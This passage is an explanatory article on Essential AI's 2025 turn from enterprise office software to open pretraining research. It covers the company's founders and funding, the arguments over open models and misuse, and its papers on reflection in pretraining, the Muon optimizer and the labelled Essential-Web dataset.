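# Essential AI's 2025 turn from enterprise products to open research and open models

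## What was Essential AI before 2025, and what did it change?

Essential AI is an artificial intelligence startup in San Francisco. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar founded it in 2023 to sell software to automate tedious office work. In February 2025 the company turned to research on training language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. That year it published papers, a very large dataset and an open model called Rnj-1. Vaswani and the team reportedly moved to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2026.

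### The founders and the money

Both founders had worked at Google, where in 2017 they and six co-authors wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer. The Transformer is a design for neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called parameters. Most earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A Transformer processes a whole stretch of text together. In each of its many layers, it calculates how much the surrounding words matter to each word and mixes in information from them in proportion. During training, the calculations for all the words can run in parallel, which suits graphics chips (GPUs). Most large language models since then have used this design or a close variant.

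After Google, Vaswani and Parmar co-founded Adept, a startup working on AI agents, programs that carry out office tasks on a computer. Vaswani was chief scientist and Parmar was chief technology officer, according to *Essential AI*, a profile on the job board Welcome to the Jungle. Both left to start Essential AI. Amazon hired most of Adept's team in 2024, long after Parmar had left, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025) in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*.

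The new company raised money twice in its first year. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led a seed round of $8.3 million, which Welcome to the Jungle dates to March 2023. In December, Essential AI announced another $56.5 million from a group that March Capital led and that included Google, Nvidia and AMD, bringing the total to $64.8 million. Google, Nvidia and AMD all design chips for training AI models, so each probably had reasons beyond the financial return to want another model developer to succeed. AMD used the connection right away. Days before Essential AI had told the public much about itself, it appeared on stage with AMD to talk about using the chipmaker's new MI300X processors to serve enterprise customers (AIwire, 2023).

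### The Enterprise Brain

Essential AI called its technology the "Enterprise Brain". It was meant to handle corporate jobs such as data analysis, along with monotonous work that Vaswani described as "harder than it should be", according to Bloomberg Law's *Essential AI Comes Out of Stealth With $57 Million in Funding* (2023). In its profile on the job site Wellfound, *Essential AI*, the company promised that data analysts would work ten times as fast, a figure nobody could have measured because the software was still to come. It also said that managers without technical training would be able to query a company's data and make decisions on their own, and that the software would find the biggest risks in a supply chain and suggest improvements. VentureBeat's *Essential AI emerges from stealth with backing from Google, Nvidia and AMD* noted that financial analysts were also likely users, since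 they could analyze more companies in the same time.

The company described these products as "full-stack", meaning that it would build every layer itself, from the screen an office worker sees down to the language model underneath. The models would learn from human feedback and take on harder tasks over time. Essential AI also wanted them to give the "best user value per FLOP", meaning the most useful results for the amount of computation used (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Even as a seller of office software, the company meant to develop its own models, and it kept that part of the plan when it turned to open research in 2025.

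It is harder to establish whether any product shipped. At launch, the company had not said exactly what it was building, and VentureBeat warned that many rivals were already selling AI tools for corporate workflows. Later evidence comes mostly from job advertisements. The company advertised for a *Forward Deployed AI Engineer* to work directly with customers and "maintain Essential's product" on their systems, and for a *Backend Engineer, Forward Deployed* to do much the same. Read literally, the advertisements imply that the company had a product and customers.

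There are reasons to be careful with that reading. Neither advertisement names a product or a customer, and both list experience at the "0 to 1 stage", startup language for making the first version of something. Wellfound also listed an opening for a "Founding Product Designer", which suggests that nobody yet held the job. Built In SF's *Essential AI*, another company profile, lists only 14 employees. Startups also often write job advertisements that describe the company they hope to become. Most likely, Essential AI had at most a few trial installations at client firms and no general release.

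### Training a model, and opening it up

Essential AI's 2025 change concerned one stage of building a language model and came with a commitment to openness.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model reads a very large body of text and at each point predicts the next token, the unit of text it reads and writes, often a word or part of one. It assigns a probability to every token it knows. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error, often over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

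Post-training refers to the later stages of training, which turn a base model into a useful assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning. A model post-trained to follow instructions is called an instruct model.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. For a programming exercise, the score might depend on whether the code passes its tests. If the model never produces a good answer, RL has nothing to reinforce, so the quality of the base model limits what RL can easily add.

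A developer releases open weights when it lets anyone download a model's trained parameters. People can then run the model on their own machines and usually modify it, even if they don't know what went into it. In open science, the developer also publishes methods, data and results so that others can check and build on them. A closed lab keeps its best models' weights, data and training methods private.

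Releasing a model's weights can fall far short of open science. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's startup, released the weights of a 975-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on its training data. Outside researchers could use the model but could not have repeated its training.

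### The decision of February 2025

Essential AI changed course in February 2025, when it decided to concentrate on pretraining, according to its December 2025 post announcing Rnj-1. It planned the work in two phases, each ending in a large training run. This approach is common because a large run needs many chips, and a small company can afford very few such runs. Researchers therefore compare data and training methods on small models first, then use the best combination for the large run.

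The date comes from the company's own account, given ten months later, when it had a finished model to present. News coverage from the time is consistent with the date but doesn't confirm it. On 13 February 2025 Mathews and Goldman described Essential AI as an "AI model and product startup", so either the decision was still a few days away or the company had not yet told anyone.

Pretraining was an unusual choice at the time, because much of the industry was focused on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and owe much of their skill to RL. OpenAI had o1 and o3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had R1. Mathews and Goldman wrote that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was under pressure to improve quickly and did not yet have a reasoning model. Vaswani's reasons for choosing pretraining are discussed with the case for openness.

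Parmar was no longer there. The same article reported that Anthropic had "recently hired" her, while Vaswani was still Essential AI's chief executive. A career profile, Stackforce's *Niki Parmar*, lists her as starting at Anthropic in January 2025 and leading research on RL. Such profiles are weak evidence, but the month fits the news report, so she probably left Essential AI around the turn of the year. She went to work on RL just before Vaswani staked the company on pretraining, but neither source attributes her departure to a disagreement, and she may have left for other reasons. The timing does mean that Vaswani was running the company without his co-founder when the new course began.

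The mission statement changed as well. In 2023 the company's mission was to "deepen the partnership between humans and computers". This could describe almost any software company, and only the surrounding sentences made clear that the partners would be office workers and their employers. On the later homepage, Essential AI's *Building Instruments of Intelligence*, the goal is "an open platform" that would speed up the science and engineering of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Essential AI now offered its work to "researchers and builders", promised pretraining aimed at code, science and mathematics, and complained that too much AI progress happens "behind closed doors". The homepage no longer mentioned workflows, data analysts or supply chains.

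Vaswani's public appearances in 2025 also reflected the turn to open research. The conference biography in RAISE Summit's *Ashish Vaswani* credits him with an "Open Science philosophy". He also spoke at an AMD event for software developers, where AMD's *Developer Session Presentation Summary* lists his subject as Essential AI's "Journey with MI300X & Open Models". Essential AI had promoted the same chip on stage in December 2023, but its subject then was enterprise customers.

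### Did it give up on revenue?

Essential AI kept looking for commercial clients, at least in the first months of its turn to open research. In June 2025 Vaswani visited India and gave an interview to the newspaper Mint. Das (2025) reports in *AI's Transformer Brain Vaswani to Build India Team* that he wanted to set up a team there, get access to GPUs, find clients and bring in a local strategic investor. Essential AI was building models to automate coding and technical work in science, engineering and mathematics. Vaswani said the "core idea" was to make the best models in specific fields and then find large clients "who will license our models to build applications on".

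That is a fairly conventional business plan. In 2023, the company had intended to build the model, the software around it and the interface, and to install all of it at a customer's site. Now it would make only the model and leave the applications to its clients. This spares a small team a lot of work, since it no longer has to learn how each customer's supply chain operates. It also makes the model's quality more important. An office product can be useful even with a mediocre model, but a company that licenses only a model needs one that clients prefer to the alternatives, including those they can download for free.

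Essential AI had a good financial reason to keep clients in mind. Its two funding rounds in 2023 had raised less than $65 million, and part of that had paid for two years of work on the earlier plan. Anthropic's funding round in early 2025 raised $2 billion, about thirty times as much as those two rounds combined. A company planning large training runs with so little money will eventually need customers, new investors or a partner with spare chips, and Vaswani was looking for all three in India.

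The licensing plan is hard to reconcile with open models, though, because a large client has little reason to pay for a licence if anyone may download the weights and use them commercially. A developer could still publish a general model and charge for specialised versions, sell help with adapting the model to a client's private data, or choose a licence that is free for researchers but not for big companies. Vaswani's remarks to Das are consistent with any of these, and also with Essential AI publishing its research but keeping its most valuable models for paying clients. Four months after the decision, the company had settled on pretraining as its work, but the interview left open how much of the result it would give away.

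## Why did Vaswani choose open science and open models?

Essential AI made two separate decisions in 2025. It stopped building office software in order to do research, and it committed to publishing what it made. A company can do either without the other. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to do research with no product to sell, and kept that research private. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models while running Facebook and Instagram. So a good reason to drop the Enterprise Brain doesn't by itself explain why Essential would let anyone download its models.

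### Research instead of a product

The simplest explanation for dropping the product is probably that Essential AI had too few people. A company with about 14 employees could hardly train competitive models and also send engineers to install software at client firms. Vaswani was known for designing neural networks and had no comparable record in selling software to accountants.

The choice had a drawback that Vaswani himself had once pointed out. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Ashish Vaswani*, a collection of paraphrased remarks, he named enterprise workflows as an early use for AI models in a Stanford lecture and argued that real use can inform training in ways that isolated development may miss. Without customers, Essential AI would lose that feedback. The loss is smaller for a company working on code, which can use software tests instead of clients to check whether a program works.

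Vaswani also worried about the effect of commercial pressure on research. In an interview with India's Economic Times, he called the pressure to make money from AI models "difficult to ignore" and warned that companies might come to care less about long-term research, according to Telecom Live's *We would like to be DeepSeek in the West*. In Buteau's paraphrase of the interview, he also worried that the AI race leads companies to scale up established ideas and neglect riskier ones. By September, the concern was in a Bloomberg headline, *Ex-Googler Who Sparked AI Boom Fears Progress Is Plateauing* (2025).

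Llion Jones, another co-author of the Transformer paper and now chief technology officer of the startup Sakana AI, has made a similar complaint. VentureBeat reported that he blamed an "immense amount of pressure" from investors for narrowing the field's research. Fortune (2026) described a sense in June that science had become less of a priority at Google DeepMind than in the years just before ChatGPT, though the lab still had a large team working on scientific problems. Jones and Vaswani both ran startups that stood to gain if investors believed the big companies were missing something, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

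The feared plateau has not happened. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the best-known open model of early 2025, for economically valuable work. By August 2026, according to the paper, two Chinese open models could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had taken Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. Commercial rivals paid for much of this fast progress. Vaswani could still be right that the race deprives unusual ideas of funding, but that is much harder to check because nobody can count the breakthroughs that were missed.

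### Why publish the results?

None of this required openness. For that, Vaswani offered an argument about science and another about who gets to use AI.

Essential AI argues on its homepage that "science accelerates when knowledge is shared". It complains that companies are privatising breakthroughs and that "the open exchange that built modern AI is fading". Once an idea is public, other people can take it further than its inventors could alone. In his 2025 talk at AMD, according to Buteau's summary, Vaswani credited open exchange with the continuing development of the Transformer.

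The Transformer is about the best example of the benefits of open research. Google published the design, and researchers everywhere improved on it, which greatly benefited the field. But it also helps explain why companies became secretive, because OpenAI used Google's published idea to build ChatGPT, which then competed with Google. The argument therefore gives the public a good reason to want open research, but gives any particular company a weaker reason to pay for it.

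Vaswani may well have fully believed the scientific case for openness, but Essential AI also had business reasons for it. Unlike Google, it had no dominant product to protect and few secrets that a larger lab would have wanted. It needed recruits, chips and partners, and good published work helps attract all of them.

Vaswani also described a more ambitious hope in his AMD talk, according to Buteau. Scientists would work with AI models as apprentices, and what they learned together would go back into open models, so that later users could tackle harder problems. Releasing weights isn't enough to achieve this, because someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine sends nothing back to the developer. A closed lab, by contrast, can see how people use its service and may be able to train on that usage. Vaswani's plan would need researchers to volunteer their results.

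One of Vaswani's reasons is that closed development leaves AI in few hands. In the Economic Times interview, he said that too little collaboration could widen inequality in AI capabilities. When he announced Rnj-1 in December 2025, he wrote that the "equitable diffusion" of AI depends on open development.

In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, according to Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Anyone in Chennai who relied on those models had no recourse, whereas a researcher there with a downloaded model could have kept working.

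A downloaded model still needs a computer to run on, though. Even at four bits per parameter, Thinking Machines' 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling, takes up about 490 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Most people who want to use it will have to rent machines, often from the three companies that, according to Brookings, control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing. An 8-billion-parameter model stored the same way needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop, so small open models serve Vaswani's purpose better than their benchmark scores suggest. Vaswani seems to have seen the limits of the argument, since Buteau reports that he presented openness as a strategy without promising that it would prevent inequality.

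### "DeepSeek in the West"

The Economic Times interview ran under the headline "We would like to be DeepSeek in the West". Telecom Live's copy has no date, but the interview probably ran after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, since the comparison would have meant little to most readers before then.

R1 was a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and use them commercially, and it described its reinforcement learning method in a paper, but it did not release the training data. On 27 January investors sold technology shares heavily because they feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer than expected. Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to NITI Aayog (2025), the Indian government's policy think tank.

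R1 made an open strategy look much more plausible for Essential AI, which changed course within weeks. It showed that open developers did not have to trail far behind the rich closed labs, which had been easy to doubt until then. DeepSeek had become famous by giving its work away, which a small company without a marketing budget could hope to copy. R1 also meant that American developers who wanted to build on the best free model would have to use a Chinese one.

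That last point mattered to at least one of Essential AI's backers. Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Kushner, the head of Thrive Capital, which had led the company's seed round, criticised "pro America" technologists for "openly supporting a Chinese model". Kushner also accused DeepSeek of training R1 on leading American models. An American DeepSeek would have met his objection to supporting a Chinese model. There is no evidence that Kushner influenced the decision, but the idea would have been easier to pitch to an investor like him in February 2025 than a month earlier.

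Essential AI differed most from DeepSeek in its funding. Kevin Xu, a technology writer interviewed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, described DeepSeek as a "university-like AI research lab" with "no pressure to commercialize whatsoever". It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which funded it. Essential AI was backed by venture capitalists, who expect a return, and Vaswani was soon looking for clients to license its models.

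When Vaswani announced Rnj-1 in December 2025, he praised the "few stalwarts" protecting open-source AI in the United States. A year later the country had more open models, but the Chinese ones were still ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, while Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, a Mozilla report put Chinese open models about four months behind and found them drastically cheaper to use.

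These figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues warn that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so a single set of tests can't compare models fairly over several years. Still, a delay of three to six months is short, which lends some support to the worry in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) that the American bet on frontier models is losing ground to cheaper open ones.

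Inkling satisfies the patriotic argument for open models better than the scientific one. It gave American developers a very large model of their own, which is what advocates of an American DeepSeek want. But outside scientists can't repeat its training, so it falls short of the shared knowledge Vaswani argues for.

Amazon, Thinking Machines and Nvidia all have far more money than Essential AI ever raised. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* that Nvidia launched another open model in December. The three companies' move into open models is good news for anyone who wanted American ones, but it weakens the case that Essential AI in particular had to build them.

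### Will open AI prevail?

In announcing Rnj-1, Vaswani wrote that the long-term advancement and fair spread of AI technologies would "crucially depend on their development in the Open". If he is right, closed labs should eventually stall or fall behind, but so far they haven't.

Nathan Lambert, whom Turing Post introduces as an "open model advocate", is nonetheless one of the more serious doubters. He has worked as a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. On his podcast, Interconnects, he predicted that the best open models would soon fall behind the best closed ones in overall ability, mainly because their developers have less computing power. According to his notes on PodRocket, he talked to most of the Chinese labs that release large open models and concluded that they were "heavily resource limited" and had no immediate way to scale up training as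 the big American labs were doing. He cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that gave Google about 25% of AI computing power, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have more resources, but Lambert found them more conservative about safety and security.

Raschka's 93-day delay doesn't rule out a widening gap. If closed models are improving faster than before, three months now represents more progress than it used to. The comparison also leaves out whatever the closed labs have built but not released. Lambert knows the evidence for recent open models is strong, but in another episode, listed on Apple Podcasts, he says he still expects American closed labs to "clearly draw ahead."

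Lambert's own numbers support a better reply, which is that computing power isn't everything. Anthropic had about a quarter of Google's computing power and still produced Mythos, a model he calls a watershed for cybersecurity. But even 6% of the world's supply is far more than Essential AI could afford, so this reply applies much more to a well-funded open developer than to a small one.

Vaswani argued that more computing power is not the only way forward. According to Buteau, Vaswani co-authored an earlier study, *Scale Efficiently*, which found that a model with a different shape could match the quality of a standard design with fewer parameters and faster training, an encouraging result for a small lab. The study also found that methods that worked at one scale did not always work on larger models. This is a problem for Essential AI, which planned to test ideas on small models before each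 large run.

I think Lambert's forecast is more likely than Vaswani's to be right about the most capable models, but open models could still do most of the world's routine AI work. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Lambert expects something similar. In his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), he describes open models as a complement to strong closed ones and expects businesses to adapt the open models to their own work.

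### Who pays?

Fireworks' business also shows how hard it can be to make money from developing open models. When a customer pays a hosting company to run an open model, the developer who spent millions training it may get nothing. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear among investors that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the closed labs' profits. A startup whose only product is a model would suffer even more than those labs.

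Companies that sell something else can fund open models more easily. Nvidia can give models away because people need chips to run them. Lambert also expects new ways of funding open models to emerge as more organisations realise that they can't safely depend on a single company for access to AI. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 gave foreign governments and businesses a good reason to think so. But in 2025 this kind of funding was mostly a hope, and Essential AI had no chip business to fund its models. According to Buteau, Vaswani wanted to combine long-term research with a sustainable business. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain who would pay for a model they could download.

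### What if someone misuses a released model?

A closed lab can watch for dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw a model. None of this works after a developer releases the weights, because copies stay on other people's machines. Users can also train a model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. According to Carnegie India (2026), the debate over open AI centres on the tension between this removal of safeguards by malicious actors and the benefits of wider access and collaboration.

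Lambert replies that the delay between closed and open models is itself a safety measure. He calls it a "total blessing" that 6 to 18 months pass before someone openly reproduces a closed lab's new ability, since this leaves time to see what the ability can do and prepare for it. I find this fairly convincing, but the argument gets weaker as open developers catch up. Raschka's figure of 93 days doesn't contradict Lambert's, because Raschka measured from published scores, while Lambert counts from when a closed lab has the ability internally. It does suggest that the true delay is now closer to six months than eighteen.

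Chip industry leaders offered a different defence in Fortune's (2026) coverage of AMD's July conference, arguing that heavy regulation of American open models could push companies towards Chinese ones, which American firms say have fewer safeguards. This is partly right, because if a comparable Chinese model is already free to download, one more American model adds little danger. But the argument applies only to developers who follow others' releases, and a company that became the DeepSeek of the West would sometimes release models with abilities that nobody had released before. AMD executives also cited open models with "open constitutions" as early self-regulation, but gave no specifics. Written principles would do little to stop someone who has a model's weights and is willing to retrain it.

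Essential AI's December 2025 post releasing Rnj-1 doesn't discuss misuse. The omission is forgivable for that model, since far larger open models were already available and an 8-billion-parameter one was unlikely to give a criminal much that was new. But the company was aiming for frontier ability in code and science, and Vaswani needed an answer to the misuse objection before it got there, because a model that is very good at finding bugs or planning chemistry experiments is also useful to attackers.

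## What did the 2025 papers and dataset show?

Between April and June 2025, Essential AI published a study of how language models learn to correct mistakes, a study of the Muon training method, and the Essential-Web dataset. All three concerned pretraining, although reinforcement learning (RL) was still drawing most of the attention. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought DeepSeek's R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's RL work on language models.

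### Why bet on pretraining?

In its December 2025 post on Rnj-1, Essential AI defended its bet on pretraining by arguing that compression is necessary for simulating intelligence. Better prediction allows better compression, because a coding program can store the next token in about −log₂ *p* bits if the model gives it probability *p*. A token with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Pretraining lowers the average of −log *p*, so it makes the model a better compressor of text.

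To compress text well, a model has to learn whatever makes the text predictable. After "37 × 43 =", a model that can multiply puts nearly all its probability on 1591 and can store the answer in almost no space, while a model that can't has to spread its probability over many numbers.

This is a good reason to think pretraining matters, but DeepSeek could have agreed, since R1 also began as a pretrained base model. To justify working on pretraining instead of RL, Essential AI needed the stronger claim that better pretraining would bring gains RL could not provide more cheaply.

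### Do models correct mistakes before RL?

DeepSeek had reported that reflection, re-examining and correcting one's reasoning, emerged in R1 through RL. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton, Singla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could already do this before any RL.

The researchers gave each model a question along with a worked solution that contained a mistake. For school arithmetic problems, they had another model, DeepSeek-V3, turn a correct solution into a short computer program, change one thing in it and translate it back into English. The seven kinds of change were multiplying a starting number (so that 8 apples became 16, for example), getting the first or last calculation wrong, leaving out the first or last calculation, and adding a needless step at the beginning or the end. The researchers discarded any solution that still reached the right answer,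 and kept 8,223 of a possible 8,463 (seven for each of 1,209 questions).

The researchers then added the word "Wait," to the flawed reasoning and let the model continue. A model that followed the flawed reasoning would give the wrong answer, so they measured recovery as the share of questions it still got right. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to identify responses that openly pointed out an error. When compared with human judgements, its flags were almost always right, but it missed between a quarter and two fifths of the real cases, so the figures for open corrections are probably too low. Similar tests covered code, logic and general knowledge, making six tests in all.

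Most of the models came from the Allen Institute for AI, which had released its OLMo-2 models with checkpoints, copies saved during pretraining. Shah and colleagues tested 40 of these checkpoints, which came from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and had been trained on 38 billion to 6 trillion tokens. Outsiders could not have run this study on a closed lab's models, so it is a good example of the open science that Vaswani was arguing for.

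Models recovered from mistakes more often with more training. Accuracy on all six tests rose with the logarithm of training compute, which the researchers estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The average correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfectly straight line. After 198 billion tokens, about 5% of its eventual pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 could already correct some mistakes in maths, code and logic. By then it had used about 1/140 as much compute as the most heavily trained checkpoint. On one puzzle it wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and changed its answer to 8. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones also recovered more often.

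The word "Wait," made a real difference. Models sometimes recovered without it, and they did much better when the added text was "Wait, I made a mistake". Plain "Wait," fell in between, and its accuracy closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

Here *e* is the share of responses in which the model openly points out an error, *a* is the accuracy of those responses, and *b* is the accuracy from silent recovery, with no added text. With made-up values of 40%, 60% and 20%, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 36%. So "Wait," seems to help mainly by getting the model to look for the mistake openly.

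Some of these results are less impressive than they sound. Models recovered in 231 of 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a test, but a pairing counted if the model succeeded on just one question, sometimes out of thousands. The researchers also treated every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake. A model that has become better at arithmetic may instead solve the problem from scratch. On the arithmetic tests, the gains came mostly from responses that explicitly noted an error, which partly answers this objection.

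The models were much worse at correcting their own mistakes. This test was deliberately hard, using only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong. With more pretraining, the models pointed out errors more often but were not much better at fixing them. The correlation between accuracy and compute averaged only 0.36, and was 0.09 on a test of general knowledge. In a separate check on the arithmetic problems, models generally gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one after reading flawed reasoning. This preference weakened with training and nearly disappeared in some of the largest checkpoints.

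Essential AI later claimed that these early signs of reflection had vindicated its thesis about pretraining. AMD, an investor whose chips ran the tests, had already called the study "groundbreaking" in *Pretraining Just Got Smarter* (2025). The study is strong evidence against the idea that RL creates reflection from nothing, but it doesn't show how much RL adds. In DeepSeek's case, RL added a lot. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. According to ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, R1-Zero scored 71% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, against about 40% for DeepSeek-V3.

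A direct test of the bet, which Shah and colleagues didn't run, would apply the same RL to checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and compare the results for the money spent. They called it "an open question" how this early reflection develops during post-training, and guessed that a model needs to pass some threshold in pretraining before it is likely to become a good reasoner. They did find that checkpoints with more pretraining needed fewer words to solve a given number of the flawed problems, so extra pretraining can save money each time someone uses the model. But the results are about as encouraging for RL as for pretraining, because they show that base models already produce some of the good answers that RL reinforces.

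### A faster way to pretrain

In May, Essential AI turned to the cost of pretraining with *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), a paper about optimizers. An optimizer is the part of the training software that determines how to change the model's parameters. After each batch of text, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each parameter increased slightly. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Most optimizers also use momentum, a running sum of recent gradients, so noise from individual batches partly cancels out. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

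Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts each matrix as a whole. It starts from the momentum matrix M, which has a standard factorisation:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe directions, and Σ contains the singular values, which measure the momentum's strength in each direction. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes the momentum about equally strong in all of them.

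If the momentum matrix is diag(3, 0.1), with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an ordinary momentum step would go 30 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon turns the matrix into diag(1, 1), so its step goes equally far in both. To save time, it approximates this result with a short series of matrix multiplications instead of calculating U and V. These multiplications bring every singular value to between about 0.7 and 1.3.

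AdamW would do nearly the same in this example because it rescales each number separately. The two optimizers differ when the important directions involve several parameters at once. For example, the matrix with rows (1.55, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.55) also has singular values of 3 and 0.1. If the gradients stay steady, AdamW moves all four numbers by about the same amount, so its step is proportional to a matrix of ones. That matrix has singular values of 2 and 0, which means the step drops the weaker direction. Muon again gives diag(1, 1), which weights both directions equally.

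Essential AI's main finding was that the Muon optimizer gave a better trade-off between time and chips when training with large batches, so a developer could finish sooner or use fewer chips. Spreading bigger batches over more chips can shorten training, but beyond a certain batch size each token improves the model less, and the run needs more tokens in total. The researchers trained models with 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on between 8 and 128 of Google's TPU chips. They measured how long each optimizer took to reach the same error.

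Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW. This advantage held steady or grew as batches got larger, which matters most to developers with a lot of chips. In a comparison of models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon at every size to reach one particular error level.

The researchers' 4-billion-parameter model is small next to the leading models, and they trained it on only 50 billion tokens, when a common rule of thumb recommends about 80 billion. They also compared the models' prediction error, not how well they did useful tasks.

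The paper also offers a way to choose two important settings with less compute. The learning rate controls the size of each step, and weight decay steadily shrinks the parameters. Trying every combination of eight values of each on a model with 3.7 billion parameters would take 64 full training runs. Each run takes 100 hours on 128 chips, so the search would use about 820,000 chip-hours. Developers usually tune a small model instead and carry the settings over to a large one using a set of scaling rules called muP. But muP is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network of width *n*, the error in the best setting is roughly a constant divided by *n*.

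Essential AI's "telescoping" search corrects for this drift in stages. It begins with an eight-by-eight grid of settings on a very small model. Doubling the model's width roughly quadruples the compute for each run, so the next round tries about a quarter as many combinations, packed more closely around the best one so far. Each round therefore uses about the same amount of compute, and even a very wide model needs few rounds. The researchers described the compute needed for tuning as "near-negligible", which seems too generous. By their own analysis, if a developer wanted high confidence in the settings, the final training run could be as little as 20% of the total compute, with tuning taking the other 80%.

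Essential AI's recommendation to use Muon has held up well. The company used it to train Rnj-1, and *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 use variants of it. Essential AI deserves only part of the credit, because Moonshot AI's researchers had already shown that Muon needed less computation than AdamW.

Chen and colleagues also proved that Muon doesn't always help. If the noise in the gradients is equally strong in every direction and much stronger than the signal, Muon's average step is no better than an ordinary gradient step with a different learning rate. They found an advantage when some tasks are much rarer than others. In a simplified model with one common and one rare task, Muon learns both at the same pace once the batches are large enough. If the rare task makes up 1% of the examples, each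 batch needs at least 69 examples. This may partly explain why Essential AI saw Muon's advantage persist in large batches.

Unlike AdamW, Muon also does not adjust for how much each gradient varies from batch to batch. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (Li, Fan and Li, 2026) added this adjustment by scaling down the most variable entries before Muon's usual step. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this version matched Muon's final error in about 25% fewer steps.

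### A dataset with labels

The dataset, *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust, Romanski and colleagues, 2025), followed in June. It began as 248.4 billion documents from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 70.5 billion. Keeping only English documents removed about half of these, and quality filters cut the rest to 23.6 billion, which contain 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 each.

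Other open datasets were already this large, but it was hard to find particular kinds of pages in them. Someone who wanted chemistry pages had to train a program to recognise chemistry and run it over hundreds of millions of documents. Every document in Essential-Web has labels in 12 categories. Three give the subject in increasing detail, using a public-domain system similar to the Dewey numbers in libraries, in which 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Others cover the type of page, the depth of reasoning, the education a reader needs, technical correctness, and damage from converting the web page to plain text.

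With these labels, building a specialised dataset becomes a database search. In plain words, the filter for the dataset's "Top Math" collection keeps a document if:

- its subject code begins with 51
- it is a suitable type of page, such as a tutorial or a question-and-answer forum
- it contains at least basic reasoning
- its technical correctness is "Highly Correct" or "Exceptionally Correct".

This filter finds 19.8 million documents, with 29 billion tokens.

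The researchers first used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, to label about 105 million documents, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small model labelled the whole collection of 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on 512 AMD chips. That is about 73 documents per second on each GPU, close to the 70 that the researchers measured in a speed test. The larger model labelled 1.4 per second, so it would have taken about a year on the same chips.

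The labels are fairly good but uneven. The researchers compared them with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a score called kappa that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

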